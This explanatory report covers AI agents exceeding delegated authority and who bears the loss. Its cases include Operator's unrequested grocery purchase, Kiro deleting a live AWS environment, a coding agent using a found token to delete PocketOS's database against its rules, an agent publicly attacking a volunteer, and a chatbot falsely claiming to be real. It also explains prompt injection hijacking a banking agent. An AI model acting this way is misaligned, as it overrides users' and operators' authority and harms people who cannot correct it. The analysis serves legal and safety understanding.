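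The researchers warn that their counts cover only documented failures and do not measure how often these failures happen in use. They draw no conclusions from differences in the size of the counts. Public catalogues may over-represent severe harm, consumer products and stories in the English-language press, and they rarely include failures that a company catches internally. The AI Incident Database's only report of the egg purchase is Fowler's own column. Another customer might have complained only to Instacart, leaving no public record. The catalogues do not record how many tasks AI agents complete without trouble, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

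The incidents run from 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent, so some of the apparent effect of autonomy may be due to differences between older and newer products.

### How confusion about roles changes with autonomy

The incidents can show what form confusion takes. At low autonomy, it usually begins with something a chatbot says about itself, as when the therapy characters claimed to have licences. The person who believes the claim is the one who acts on it. In one case, a chatbot with an invented persona told a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment "I'm REAL" and gave him an address. He died while trying to get there.

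When an AI system acts with more autonomy, confusion about its role can reach people who never chose to use it. In 2020 a bot built on the language model GPT-3 spent about a week answering questions on Reddit, including some about suicide, and readers upvoted its comments as if a person had written them. Customers of Cursor took "Sam", its AI support bot, to be speaking for the company. In 2026 an AI agent whose task was to contribute code submitted some to a software project, and a volunteer rejected it because an AI had written it. The agent then looked him up and published a post accusing him of discrimination.

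Wang and colleagues attribute the change to the user being involved less often. An advisor that misreads "find" as "buy" can at worst recommend a purchase, which the user will notice before paying, but an AI agent can complete the purchase before the user learns of the mistake. They point out that the same request for eggs would have produced a list if the software could only report. Its provider chose to let it buy, so a more capable model is not the only remedy.

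None of the 695 incidents involved an AI agent acting for parties with conflicting interests, which is another kind of role confusion. Such cases may be rare, but users may also fail to notice them, as in Riedl and Desai's example of the two prices.

### Kiro and the engineer's permissions

An agent's authority can also extend further than the person who granted it intended. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, let its coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. According to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro chose to delete the system's environment and rebuild it, which interrupted the service for 13 hours. The interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, in one region in mainland China.

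Such changes normally needed a second person's approval. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineers who ran them, with the same permissions, and that the engineers in this case did not need that approval. Wang and colleagues classify the incident as an overextension of delegated authority. AWS had given an engineer elevated access for their own work. Kiro inherited that access and the engineer's place in the approval process, and used both for a decision the engineer had not made.

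Amazon denies that this was an AI failure. It blames "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same interruption. It also says no customers contacted it about the interruption. The company told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorisation by default. It denies the newspaper's claim that a second incident affected AWS.

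The argument resumed in March, when Fortune (2026) reported on internal documents about a "trend of incidents" at Amazon. The documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but the reference disappeared before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused that incident.

The two sides disagree less about the December interruption than their language suggests. Amazon says the permissions were too broad, and Wang and colleagues also attribute the failure to how people had set the system up. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same access could have deleted the environment by hand, but the engineer would first have had to decide to do it, and might have hesitated or asked a colleague. Broad permissions are more dangerous when the person who holds them no longer chooses each action. Amazon's remedy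 included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which puts a second human judgement back into the process.

### Delegation regret

Fowler and Amazon's engineers got results they did not want. In *Assistant or Actor*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked whether people also object when an AI agent does a competent job without checking first. They use the term "delegation regret" for the feeling that an agent should not have acted without the user's authorisation, even if it made no error.

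The participants were 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw, the open-source agent in the study, which runs on the user's own computer and can execute commands, edit files and send messages. Each session lasted about 45 minutes, including surveys. The students spent 25 to 30 of those minutes on five tasks, using invented documents and a test email account. After each task, they rated OpenClaw on seven scales from 1 to 5 and wrote about what had been most confusing or risky.

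| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for approval before it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder of documents | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers and recommend one | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Identify the right file to submit for a grade and check for missing materials | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

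OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students remarked on this, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. They wanted to give approval significantly more for this task than for any other, and their trust was significantly lower than for every other task except the schedule. Ratings did not differ significantly between tasks for how much supervision OpenClaw needed, how well students understood what it was about to do, or how much they wanted to check the result.

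The wish for approval was weakest in the submission check, which the researchers had designed as the task with the most to lose, so the size of the stakes does not explain the pattern. In that task OpenClaw only named a file, and the student could check it before submitting. OpenClaw acted as an advisor there and as an agent in the email task, and the students judged it differently in the two roles.

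Many students were satisfied with the email itself. One thought it risky to let OpenClaw send it unchecked but added that "it did a good job with the information provided". Students reacted similarly, but less strongly, to the scheduling task. OpenClaw saved the schedule as a file in the student's folder, which surprised eight students. The schedule was useful and the file was easy to delete, so their complaint was that OpenClaw hadn't told them about saving it. On average, students had little wish to approve actions on that task, which suggests that most would have been content with being told.

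The evidence that students disliked the action rather than the output is weaker for the email task than the researchers imply, because that task also received the lowest rating for success. Students may have trusted it less partly because the message was less satisfactory, or they may have rated its success lower because OpenClaw sent the message too soon. The average ratings don't distinguish between these explanations. The written comments favour the second, but the form asked students for the most confusing or risky part of the task, which invited complaints.

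"Unauthorised" also means something weaker here than in Fowler's case, where he objected to an action outside his request. The assignment was to draft and send an email. One student admitted telling OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still wanted a person to review it first, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". A human assistant with those instructions would have had actual authority to send the message. Delegation regret can therefore arise even when the software has done what the user asked.

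Twenty students from one department are too few to show how the public would react. The email was the only task whose result was both irreversible and visible to an outsider, so the study cannot show which property mattered, or whether students were simply nervous about writing to a professor. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, and a version of OpenClaw that showed drafts before sending might have caused much less regret. The researchers acknowledge these limits and propose an experiment that varies reversibility and visibility separately. They expect less technical users, and people sending real emails, to react at least as strongly, which is plausible but untested.

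The contrast between tasks is large, even though the group is small. Students who wanted to approve emails had little wish to approve file searches or recommendations. At the end, 15 asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts. Eighteen considered OpenClaw riskier than an ordinary chatbot, but none ruled out using it.

### Whether access amounts to consent

A provider could argue that people who give an AI agent access to their accounts have accepted the risk that it will buy something. Fowler had signed up for an early preview of a product that OpenAI promoted for ordering groceries, among other things. He logged in to accounts that held his credit cards and then left the software unattended.

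On this argument, being able to do something amounts to having permission to do it. Pochampally and colleagues distinguish an AI agent's "scope of action" from the user's "scope of authorization". Once Fowler had logged in, Operator's scope of action included any purchase Instacart would charge to his card, but his request authorized only a search. Agency law makes the same distinction for people. Giving an employee a company card to pay for a hotel does not authorize them to buy a television with it.

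Fowler also had little chance to give Operator less authority. It needed the logins to search, and the logins also gave it access to the cards. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in many of their incidents, where users could easily hand over authority but had almost no way to limit it. A person's consent to everything is weak evidence of what they wanted if their only alternative was not to use the product.

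Accepting a risk normally means knowing about it. Fowler arguably accepted the risk that Operator would recommend overpriced eggs, but he had not thought about the saved cards, and OpenAI had announced that Operator should ask before placing an order. Readers of OpenAI's safety report would have known that confirmations sometimes failed, but few people read a technical report before using a tool to compare grocery prices. OpenAI treated the missing confirmation as a failure of its product and did not blame Fowler for giving Operator access.

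The argument is stronger against a company such as Amazon, which built Kiro, wrote its own access rules and could have required a second approval from the start. But AWS could accept the risk only for itself, and its customers in China had given Kiro no access. Instacart had not agreed to Fowler's experiment either. It received an order from his account, with his address and card, and nothing in the order showed that he had asked only for a price.

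## Amazon v. Perplexity: who acts when an AI agent shops

Instacart filled the order that Operator placed, but Amazon objected to a rival's AI agent shopping in its store. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can browse and buy for its user. The courts had to decide who accesses an online store when software does the browsing. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from the western United States, ruled that the user does. It was the first federal appeals court to apply American anti-hacking law to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

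### How the Comet assistant shops

Suppose a Comet user who is logged in to Amazon asks the assistant to buy a kettle. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which work out the next step and send back navigation instructions. The browser carries out these instructions on the user's computer, and Amazon's servers exchange data only with that computer. The court described the assistant as something that "cannot operate wholly independently", because it needs the user's direction and the servers' instructions (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026).

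A person using an ordinary browser both chooses the kettle and clicks the button, so it is clear who bought it. Comet divides these acts among the user, Perplexity's servers and the software on the user's machine, and each could arguably be called the shopper. The user sets the goal and supplies the account and the computer, but does not choose the individual steps. The servers determine those steps, but they send nothing to Amazon and act only on a user's request. The software makes the clicks, but it has no money and is not a legal person.

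### The March 2026 injunction

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law that allows both lawsuits and prosecutions, and under a similar California act. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that the federal claim required Amazon to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or in excess of it, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon alleged that Perplexity's assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of Amazon's terms of service. Perplexity called this an "alarming expansion" of a law Congress had aimed at "breaking and entering", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026).

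On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case is pending. She found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, and that the customers' permission made no difference. JOLT Digest describes this as a sharp distinction between the user's consent and the platform's authorisation.

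The distinction came from *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures ran a site that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. With its users' permission, it used their Facebook accounts to send promotional messages to their friends. Facebook demanded in writing that it stop, but the company continued. The court held that after that demand, the users' permission was no longer enough. It compared Power Ventures to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and then brings a shotgun to the bank, which may eject that person despite the friend's permission.

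Applying the comparison to Comet assumes that Perplexity is the visitor. If the friend goes to the bank in person and consults an adviser by phone, there is no second visitor for the bank to ban.

### The Ninth Circuit's reversal

Retail Insight Network reports that the Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction during the appeal, then set it aside on 4 August.

The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges held that a program cannot be a "whoever". They wrote that however advanced the assistant is, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). This alone does not clear Perplexity, because the definition of "whoever" that the court cited includes companies, which also use tools.

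Second, the court read "access" as entering the computer system itself. Perplexity does not communicate directly with Amazon's servers, so the user entered the system, with the assistant's help. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook's platform without first passing through a user's machine.

The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary customers to prosecution for using an AI agent.

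The reasoning is harder to accept under the California act, which defines access more broadly. McCarthy notes that the court said this act, too, focuses on "the person accessing or causing the access", and again concluded that this person was the user. But Perplexity's servers select each step the browser takes on Amazon's site, which can fairly be described as "causing" the access.

The route of the data is also a poor guide to who controls a purchase. Operator, which bought Fowler's eggs, ran its browser on OpenAI's computers. If Instacart had sued OpenAI, the court's reasoning might have made OpenAI the visitor, because its computers contacted the shop. Fowler's request and login would have been the same if the browser had run on his own computer, and most users could not say which design they have. Cooley advises developers that AI agents carry more legal risk if they do not use the customer's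 computer as a relay. That gives companies a reason to route their agents through customers' computers, whether or not customers benefit.

In a comment below McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, compares the case with a 2007 dispute in which Ticketmaster sued RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce tickets. The facts are unclear, but as Goldman reads them, the brokers ran the software and RMG helped, for instance by relaying their requests through many internet addresses to avoid blocks. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. Goldman thinks the two cases can be reconciled if a software company becomes the legally relevant actor once it does enough for its users, but he calls that threshold an "undefined and currently invisible line".

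To keep its injunction, Amazon also had to show that it would suffer harm that money could not repair. Part of its evidence was that the assistant might not pick the best price or product for the user, which the court found weak and abstract. An AI agent's failure to find its user a good deal is a serious concern, as Riedl and Desai's example of the two prices shows, but customers have a better claim to raise it than Amazon does.

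### What the court left open

The judges decided only what "access" means in the two anti-hacking laws, on the evidence so far, and sent the case back to the district court. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," they wrote. They expressly did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims. They also left room for a different result with an AI agent that is more autonomous or communicates directly with a website.

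A footnote adds that the outcome "does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access" through its terms of service for users, so Amazon can still forbid its customers to shop through AI agents. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in the appeal, wrote that it welcomed the ruling because "users operate the tool, not Perplexity". That finding also makes customers responsible if they break Amazon's terms by using an agent.

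Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring anti-hacking claims against users. *Power Ventures* partly answers this. The court held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA, but that continuing to access the site after the owner has expressly withdrawn permission can. A shopper who never noticed a clause about AI agents is therefore fairly safe from the CFAA, though less so if they carry on after a personal warning from Amazon. In either case, Amazon is more likely to close the shopper's account than to sue, but a customer whose account is closed can lose their order history and digital purchases.

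Goldman sees a difficult trade-off in letting websites ban AI agents by contract. Such bans give websites a way to keep out hostile traffic, but people may unknowingly incur legal liability unless they check the terms of every site their software visits. The court did not have to resolve this trade-off because no user was a party to the case.

### Fowler's eggs under three sets of rules

The Ninth Circuit decided who accesses an online store when an AI agent shops there. Different rules, which attribute automated acts to people, determine whether the user must pay for what the agent buys. Fowler's $31.43 egg purchase is a useful test of those rules if we suppose that Instacart had refused to refund him.

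#### The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

Every US state except New York has adopted this 1999 model law. It calls a program an "electronic agent" if someone uses it to start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing each action. Despite the name, an electronic agent is a tool and not a legal agent. Under the Act, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did. Fowler therefore could not escape the purchase just by proving he had not known about it.

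The Act also has a rule for correcting errors, which a shop's terms cannot exclude. An individual who makes a mistake when dealing with another party's electronic agent can undo the transaction if that program gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. The rule fits a customer who types 11 instead of 1 on a site with no confirmation page.

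The rule fits Fowler's case badly. He made no mistake on Instacart's site, because Operator was using it for him. Instacart's checkout may well have offered a chance to cancel, but only Operator would have seen it. The rule concerns mistakes made in dealing with the other party's program, and the contract Fowler needs to undo is with Instacart. Operator was OpenAI's program, so he could not rely on the rule by arguing that his mistake lay in dealing with Operator, which skipped the confirmation. He would be left with the ordinary law of mistake, which seldom helps a buyer when the seller had no reason to suspect that anything was wrong.

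#### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. The text and official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) treat automated systems as tools with no will of their own. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing automated actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".

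The last three words give Fowler an argument, since he used Operator for the purpose of searching, but it would be difficult to win. Under the guide, courts should look objectively for the person with the strongest link to the action, considering factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and who benefited. The user need not have known about the individual steps. OpenAI controlled how Operator worked, but Fowler started it, and the eggs came to his house. A court would probably attribute the purchase to Fowler, and the Model Law does not allow it to refuse to do so solely because the result was unexpected.

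Countries can add an optional article on unexpected actions. It stops the other party from relying on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Fowler has a good case on the first condition, because OpenAI had announced that Operator should ask before ordering. He fails the second because a dozen eggs sent to a customer's own address is an ordinary order, which Instacart had no reason to question. If Operator had bought 400 cartons, Instacart should have suspected an error, and Fowler could probably have cancelled.

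This condition gives users a stake in one of Amazon's complaints, because a shop that cannot tell that software placed an order is less likely to know that the customer did not expect it. If the software identified itself, the shop would be on notice in some doubtful cases, although this would not have helped with a single carton.

The drafters made the article optional because many thought existing law could deal with surprises and feared that a special rule would interfere with it. The Model Law also does not cover the relationship between a user and the company that provides the system. It preserves any claim Fowler might have against OpenAI but does not create one.

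#### The European Law Institute's rules

On 15 April 2025, the European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for legislators, adopted model rules on AI assistants that help consumers make contracts (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). These rules are also not law. They treat the consumer's contract with the assistant's supplier separately from the contract with the shop, so they could give Fowler rights against OpenAI as well as Instacart.

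Marie Jull Sørensen, one of the drafters, explained the main provisions in the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*. Article 6 requires suppliers to build in a step at which the consumer confirms a contract or can object to it, or to let consumers opt out entirely. A supplier that chose confirmation would be legally required to ask the question that Operator failed to ask Fowler. Article 22 limits how far the assistant's actions count as the consumer's own, which gives Fowler a possible argument against Instacart too. Other articles address conflicts of interest and require suppliers to warn users about trading partners that the suppliers know to be problematic.

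If Fowler did not have to pay, Instacart would have delivered eggs that nobody had bought. The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* notes that the rules also cover suppliers' liability to third parties, so they recognise that the loss may fall on the supplier. The rules protect only consumers. Two of the drafters are preparing contract terms for automated purchases between businesses, but the Institute had not approved their May 2026 draft (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*).

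The American act and the Model Law would thus probably leave Fowler rather than Instacart to bear the cost of the eggs. This is reasonable, because a shop has to be able to rely on the orders it receives. If customers could cancel orders because their software had misunderstood them, anyone who regretted a purchase could blame the software, and the shop could rarely disprove it.

### The FTC chairman's position

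Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he rejected the idea that AI agents act independently of the people behind them. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan reports the remark in *A view from DC* and places it in the debate that followed a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ferguson thought the FTC should use its existing powers before anyone wrote new laws.

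Ferguson and the Ninth Circuit both call an AI agent a tool, but they draw opposite practical lessons from this. The court then found that the user had acted and the company had not, while Ferguson wants to stop companies from escaping liability by blaming their products. These positions are compatible, because calling the agent a tool rules out only the software as the responsible party and leaves open which person or company is responsible.

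Ferguson also claimed that whenever companies had said a system slipped out of human control, the audit trails later showed it doing what it had been told. That is too sweeping, since nobody told Operator to buy eggs. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent ran into a problem with its credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the company's live database in about nine seconds. This broke explicit safety rules PocketOS had given it.

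Brinsa answers that such systems still depend on access that people give them, and that three groups share in giving it. Developers decide when the software requires confirmation, deployers connect it to accounts and data, and users make the request. In Fowler's case, OpenAI designed the confirmation step that failed, and Fowler supplied the login. This account is more useful than Ferguson's because it allows for a result that nobody asked for.

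The chairman's remarks are not law, and Ferguson's record suggests limits to them. In 2024, when he was a commissioner, he opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that a provider is not liable merely because others could use its product to deceive. On the same day, he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what its AI could do. If a company promised that its AI agent would always ask before buying, knowing that it sometimes did not, its case would be closer to DoNotPay's. If the company had made no such promise, an unwanted purchase would be harder to bring within the FTC's powers.

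Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that American hacking laws are badly suited to AI agents, Zweifel-Keegan reports. The CFAA requires a person to access a computer intentionally. If an AI agent breaks into a system and neither its user nor its provider meant it to, no one may have violated the CFAA, because the software is not a person and the people may have lacked the intent.

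### Whether calling it a tool helps the user

The label gives users some advantages. They can choose the software they shop with, and Amazon probably cannot use anti-hacking law to take Comet away from them. A provider also cannot tell an injured customer that the AI acted on its own, as Air Canada seemed to suggest about its chatbot.

Treating an AI agent as a tool can leave users worse off after an unwanted purchase than if they had hired a person. If Fowler had asked a person to compare egg prices and they had bought a carton instead, they would have exceeded their actual authority. Fowler might have been able to refuse to pay, unless he had given the shop reason to believe that the person could buy for him. If the law treats Operator as a tool, it has no authority to exceed, so its purchase is Fowler's own by default unless he can find an exception.

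People are responsible for what they do with ordinary tools mainly because they control them. Someone who swings a hammer chooses where it lands. A Comet user chooses the goal and sees the result, but Perplexity's servers determine the steps in between. UNCITRAL's guide acknowledges that people now use systems without having much control over their programming or operation, but it still starts from the principle that the user bears the risk.

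That principle is fair between Fowler and Instacart, since Fowler chose the software and gave it his login. It is much less fair between Fowler and OpenAI, because only OpenAI, of the three, could have made the confirmation reliable. American product liability law lets someone injured by a defective hammer sue its manufacturer, but it generally does not compensate for purely financial loss, which is the only loss an unwanted carton of eggs causes. Fowler would have to rely on his contract with OpenAI, which OpenAI wrote, or on the rules that govern his card.

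## US banks' terms for AI agents: who bears the loss

Operator's unwanted egg order cost Fowler $31.43. An AI agent that can log in to a bank account could cost its user much more, and in October and November 2026 several large American banks moved to block such agents. Some also changed their terms so that customers who give an agent access bear any resulting loss. A 1978 federal law limits what those terms can do, but Congress did not write it with software agents in mind.

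### What the banks changed

In one week in mid-October, four large firms said that outside AI agents could not move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). One of them, Charles Schwab, was blocking Muse, the personal assistant Meta launched in September, dozens of times a week. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Morgan Stanley had also begun blocking outside agents, and Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, added Wells Fargo to the list.

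Most banks have kept or are moving towards read-only access, which lets an authorised service see balances and transactions but not act on them. Citi allows it for certain data-sharing providers, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). An AI agent with this access can recommend a better savings account, but the customer has to move the money.

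In November Citi (2026) added a section to its online user agreement that cautions customers against using outside AI agents. If a customer gives one their login anyway, the bank will treat everything the agent does with the account "as authorized by You". The customer is responsible even if the agent misinterprets an instruction or exceeds its authority. If the login leaks, Citi will also treat whatever a stranger does with it as authorised. The section does not apply to Citi's own AI tools.

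Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) describes similar terms, telling customers that requests made through an AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026) quotes a blunter clause from the agreement itself, under which an agent's instructions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". 송's *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (2026) reports that four other banks had also put the responsibility on customers by 21 November.

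| Bank | Restriction on outside AI agents | Terms that make the customer responsible |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Announced a block in mid-October | In place by 21 November |
| Bank of America | Announced limits on 14 October | In place by 21 November |
| Citi | No logins or transactions, by 19 October | Added in the week of 16 November |
| Charles Schwab | No moving of money, by 19 October | None reported |
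| Morgan Stanley | Blocked by 22 October | None reported |
| Wells Fargo | Restricted by 26 October | In force from 24 November |
| PNC and Citizens | None reported | In place by 21 November |

### The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act protects people whose money moves electronically without their permission. Regulation E, the federal rule that implements the act, covers personal accounts but not business accounts, and generally excludes wire transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer initiated it without actual authority and the customer received no benefit from it.

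The main exception covers transfers by someone to whom the customer gave a card, password or other means of access to the account. These transfers do not count as unauthorised, even if the person takes more than the customer allowed. Under the official commentary on the regulation, the customer is fully liable if, for example, a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority they were given. The exception ends when the customer notifies the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised.

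The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already applied much the same rule to human delegates. It treated their transactions as authorised, including ones the customer "did not want or intend", until the customer had told the bank and the bank had had a reasonable opportunity to act. The bank also offers tools that can limit a human delegate to viewing the account, but an AI agent that logs in with the customer's own password can do whatever the customer can.

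For transfers that are unauthorised, the customer's liability depends on how quickly they report the problem:

- **Within two business days of learning that a card or password was lost or stolen:** at most $50.
- **Later than that:** at most $500.
- **More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorised transfer:** no limit on further transfers that take place after the 60 days and that an earlier report would have prevented.

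These limits do not rise if the customer was careless, for example by writing a PIN on a debit card. When a customer reports an unauthorised transfer, the bank must investigate, usually within ten business days. If the dispute reaches court, the bank must prove that the transfer was authorised.

The Act forbids any agreement that waives these rights, so a bank cannot make an unauthorised transfer authorised by saying in its terms that it will "consider" it authorised. If a customer reports a transfer that the regulation covers, Citi cannot rely on its new statement that it need not investigate whether an agent's actions were valid. Citi's sentence about agents' errors makes an exception for applicable law, and Wells Fargo's liability terms have a similar qualifier. Those words may keep the terms lawful, but a customer who reads that every transfer counts as their own may never make the claim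 the law allows.

### Whether software can be a "person"

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A customer might therefore argue that the exception for trusted people cannot apply to an AI agent, but the same reasoning could remove the customer's protection altogether. By definition, an unauthorised transfer must be initiated by "a person other than the consumer", so a transfer does not qualify if the AI agent is not a person and nobody else was involved.

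A court would therefore have to look for a person behind the software, who could be the customer. The Ninth Circuit took this approach in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, holding that the user, not the AI company, accesses an online store. That ruling concerned anti-hacking laws and does not control the meaning of Regulation E, but a bank could use its reasoning to argue that a customer who uses a tool to make a transfer has initiated it.

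The other candidate is the agent's provider, which is clearly a person because it is an organisation. A customer who typed their password into the provider's system gave the provider the means of access. The provider would then be in the position of the co-worker in the commentary, and the customer would be liable until they notified the bank.

Both readings favour the bank when an AI agent simply makes a mistake. The customer's best reply is that "initiate" implies a decision to make the transfer, and that they made no such decision. If the agent also ran on the customer's own computer, so that the provider never received the password, the customer could add that they gave nobody access. A court that accepted both points would still have to identify another person who initiated the transfer. The court might read the Act in the customer's favour because Congress passed it mainly to protect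 consumers, but the wording offers little support for that reading.

### An AI agent that moves $5,000

Suppose a Citi customer wants an AI agent to act as an advisor, as Fowler did when he asked about eggs. The customer asks it to compare savings accounts and gives it their login so that it can see how much they have to save. The agent gets past Citi's block and transfers $5,000 out of the customer's current account.

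#### The agent misread the request

In the simplest version, the agent treats "compare" as an instruction to pick the best account and fund it. Citi's terms make the customer responsible for an agent's "incorrect interpretation" of instructions, which includes this mistake. Regulation E probably has the same result, because either the customer initiated the transfer through a tool or the provider initiated it with a login the customer supplied.

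Where the money goes also matters. If the $5,000 goes into a savings account in the customer's own name, the customer still has the money and earns more interest on it, so it is hard to say they received no benefit. Their loss might be a bounced rent payment or an early withdrawal penalty, and they would have to seek compensation for that from the agent's provider.

#### The agent was hijacked

Now suppose that the $5,000 goes to a thief. There are two ways this could happen, and they may have different legal results.

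In one case, the thief steals the password from the agent's provider and logs in. The customer has a strong claim under Regulation E because the thief is a person, had no authority, and did not get the password from the customer. If the customer reports the theft within two business days of learning of it, they lose at most $50 and the bank bears the other $4,950. Citi's clause on leaked logins suggests that the customer bears the loss, and the qualifier about applicable law is in a different sentence. The ban on waivers should prevent Citi from enforcing that clause against a consumer here.

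In the other, the agent follows instructions hidden in a web page about savings rates and sends the money to the thief's account, without the thief ever getting the password. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Faisal reports that under Wells Fargo's agreement, the customer bears the risk of manipulated inputs like these.

The law is least settled when a thief tricks a customer's AI agent into making a payment. A bank would compare the agent to a bookkeeper who has the customer's password and pays a forged invoice. The bookkeeper initiated the payment, so the exception for people the customer has given access to applies. Banks also generally treat a payment as authorised when a swindler tricks the customer into making it. The customer would answer that a program cannot be tricked in the way a person can, and that the thief used it to move the money. Calling the agent a tool supports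 this argument, because the thief was the person using it when the money moved. No court is known to have decided the question.

#### The customer had revoked access

In the third variation, the customer disconnects the agent in the agent's app on Monday, but the agent still has a working login session and transfers the $5,000 on Wednesday. Under Regulation E, the exception for trusted people ends only when the customer notifies the bank. If the customer told only the provider, the bank can argue that the customer is still liable, even though most people would think that disconnecting the agent had withdrawn their permission.

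If the customer also called Citi on Monday, a transfer the provider made on Wednesday would be unauthorised, and the customer would owe nothing, because customers can be liable only for unauthorised transfers made before they notify the bank. The bank could still argue that the software was the customer's tool and that no other person made the transfer, but that argument is less plausible after the customer has told everyone involved to stop it.

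Wells Fargo also holds customers responsible until they notify it, which resembles the federal rule. Its terms go further by requiring customers to keep proof that they revoked the agent's access and to produce it on request. A customer who has lost that proof should still be able to rely on Regulation E, because the bank has the burden of proof in court.

It is less clear whether changing a password counts as notice. Regulation E requires the customer to take the steps reasonably necessary to give the bank the relevant information, and the bank cannot tell from a new password that an AI agent has lost its permission. The notice rule also depends on the bank being able to recognise the person it has been told to stop. Unnamed sources told Mills that many banks cannot determine whether a customer directed an agent's activity, so a bank that receives such a notice may have to cut off every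 open session and issue new login details.

### Fraud, missing money and cheap deposits

Banks say they are protecting customers. JPMorgan has warned of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands, and says it will block outside agents until its own protective tools are ready. Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account. Albu reports that the bank is working with agent providers on liability rules and on making sure customers can trace money that an agent has moved.

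There is little evidence of actual harm. Mills's unnamed sources described agents that contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. Morgan Stanley said it had not observed rogue agents on its platforms, and Beliūnas notes that nobody has verified the most alarming claims. Still, if a bank cannot distinguish an agent from a customer or a thief, it need not wait for large losses before blocking it.

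The rival explanation is that banks could lose cheap deposits because of AI agents. American current accounts pay 0.1% on average, so $5,000 earns about $5 a year. An agent could move it to an account paying between 3.3% and 5% and earn $165 to $250. Few people bother to do this themselves, but an agent could do it for millions of customers.

Banks themselves have told regulators that AI agents could move idle deposits to products with better rates. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. The chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, estimated that paying 3% on all of it would cost them $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined annual earnings. That is close to a worst case, because people and businesses keep part of this money at hand to pay bills.

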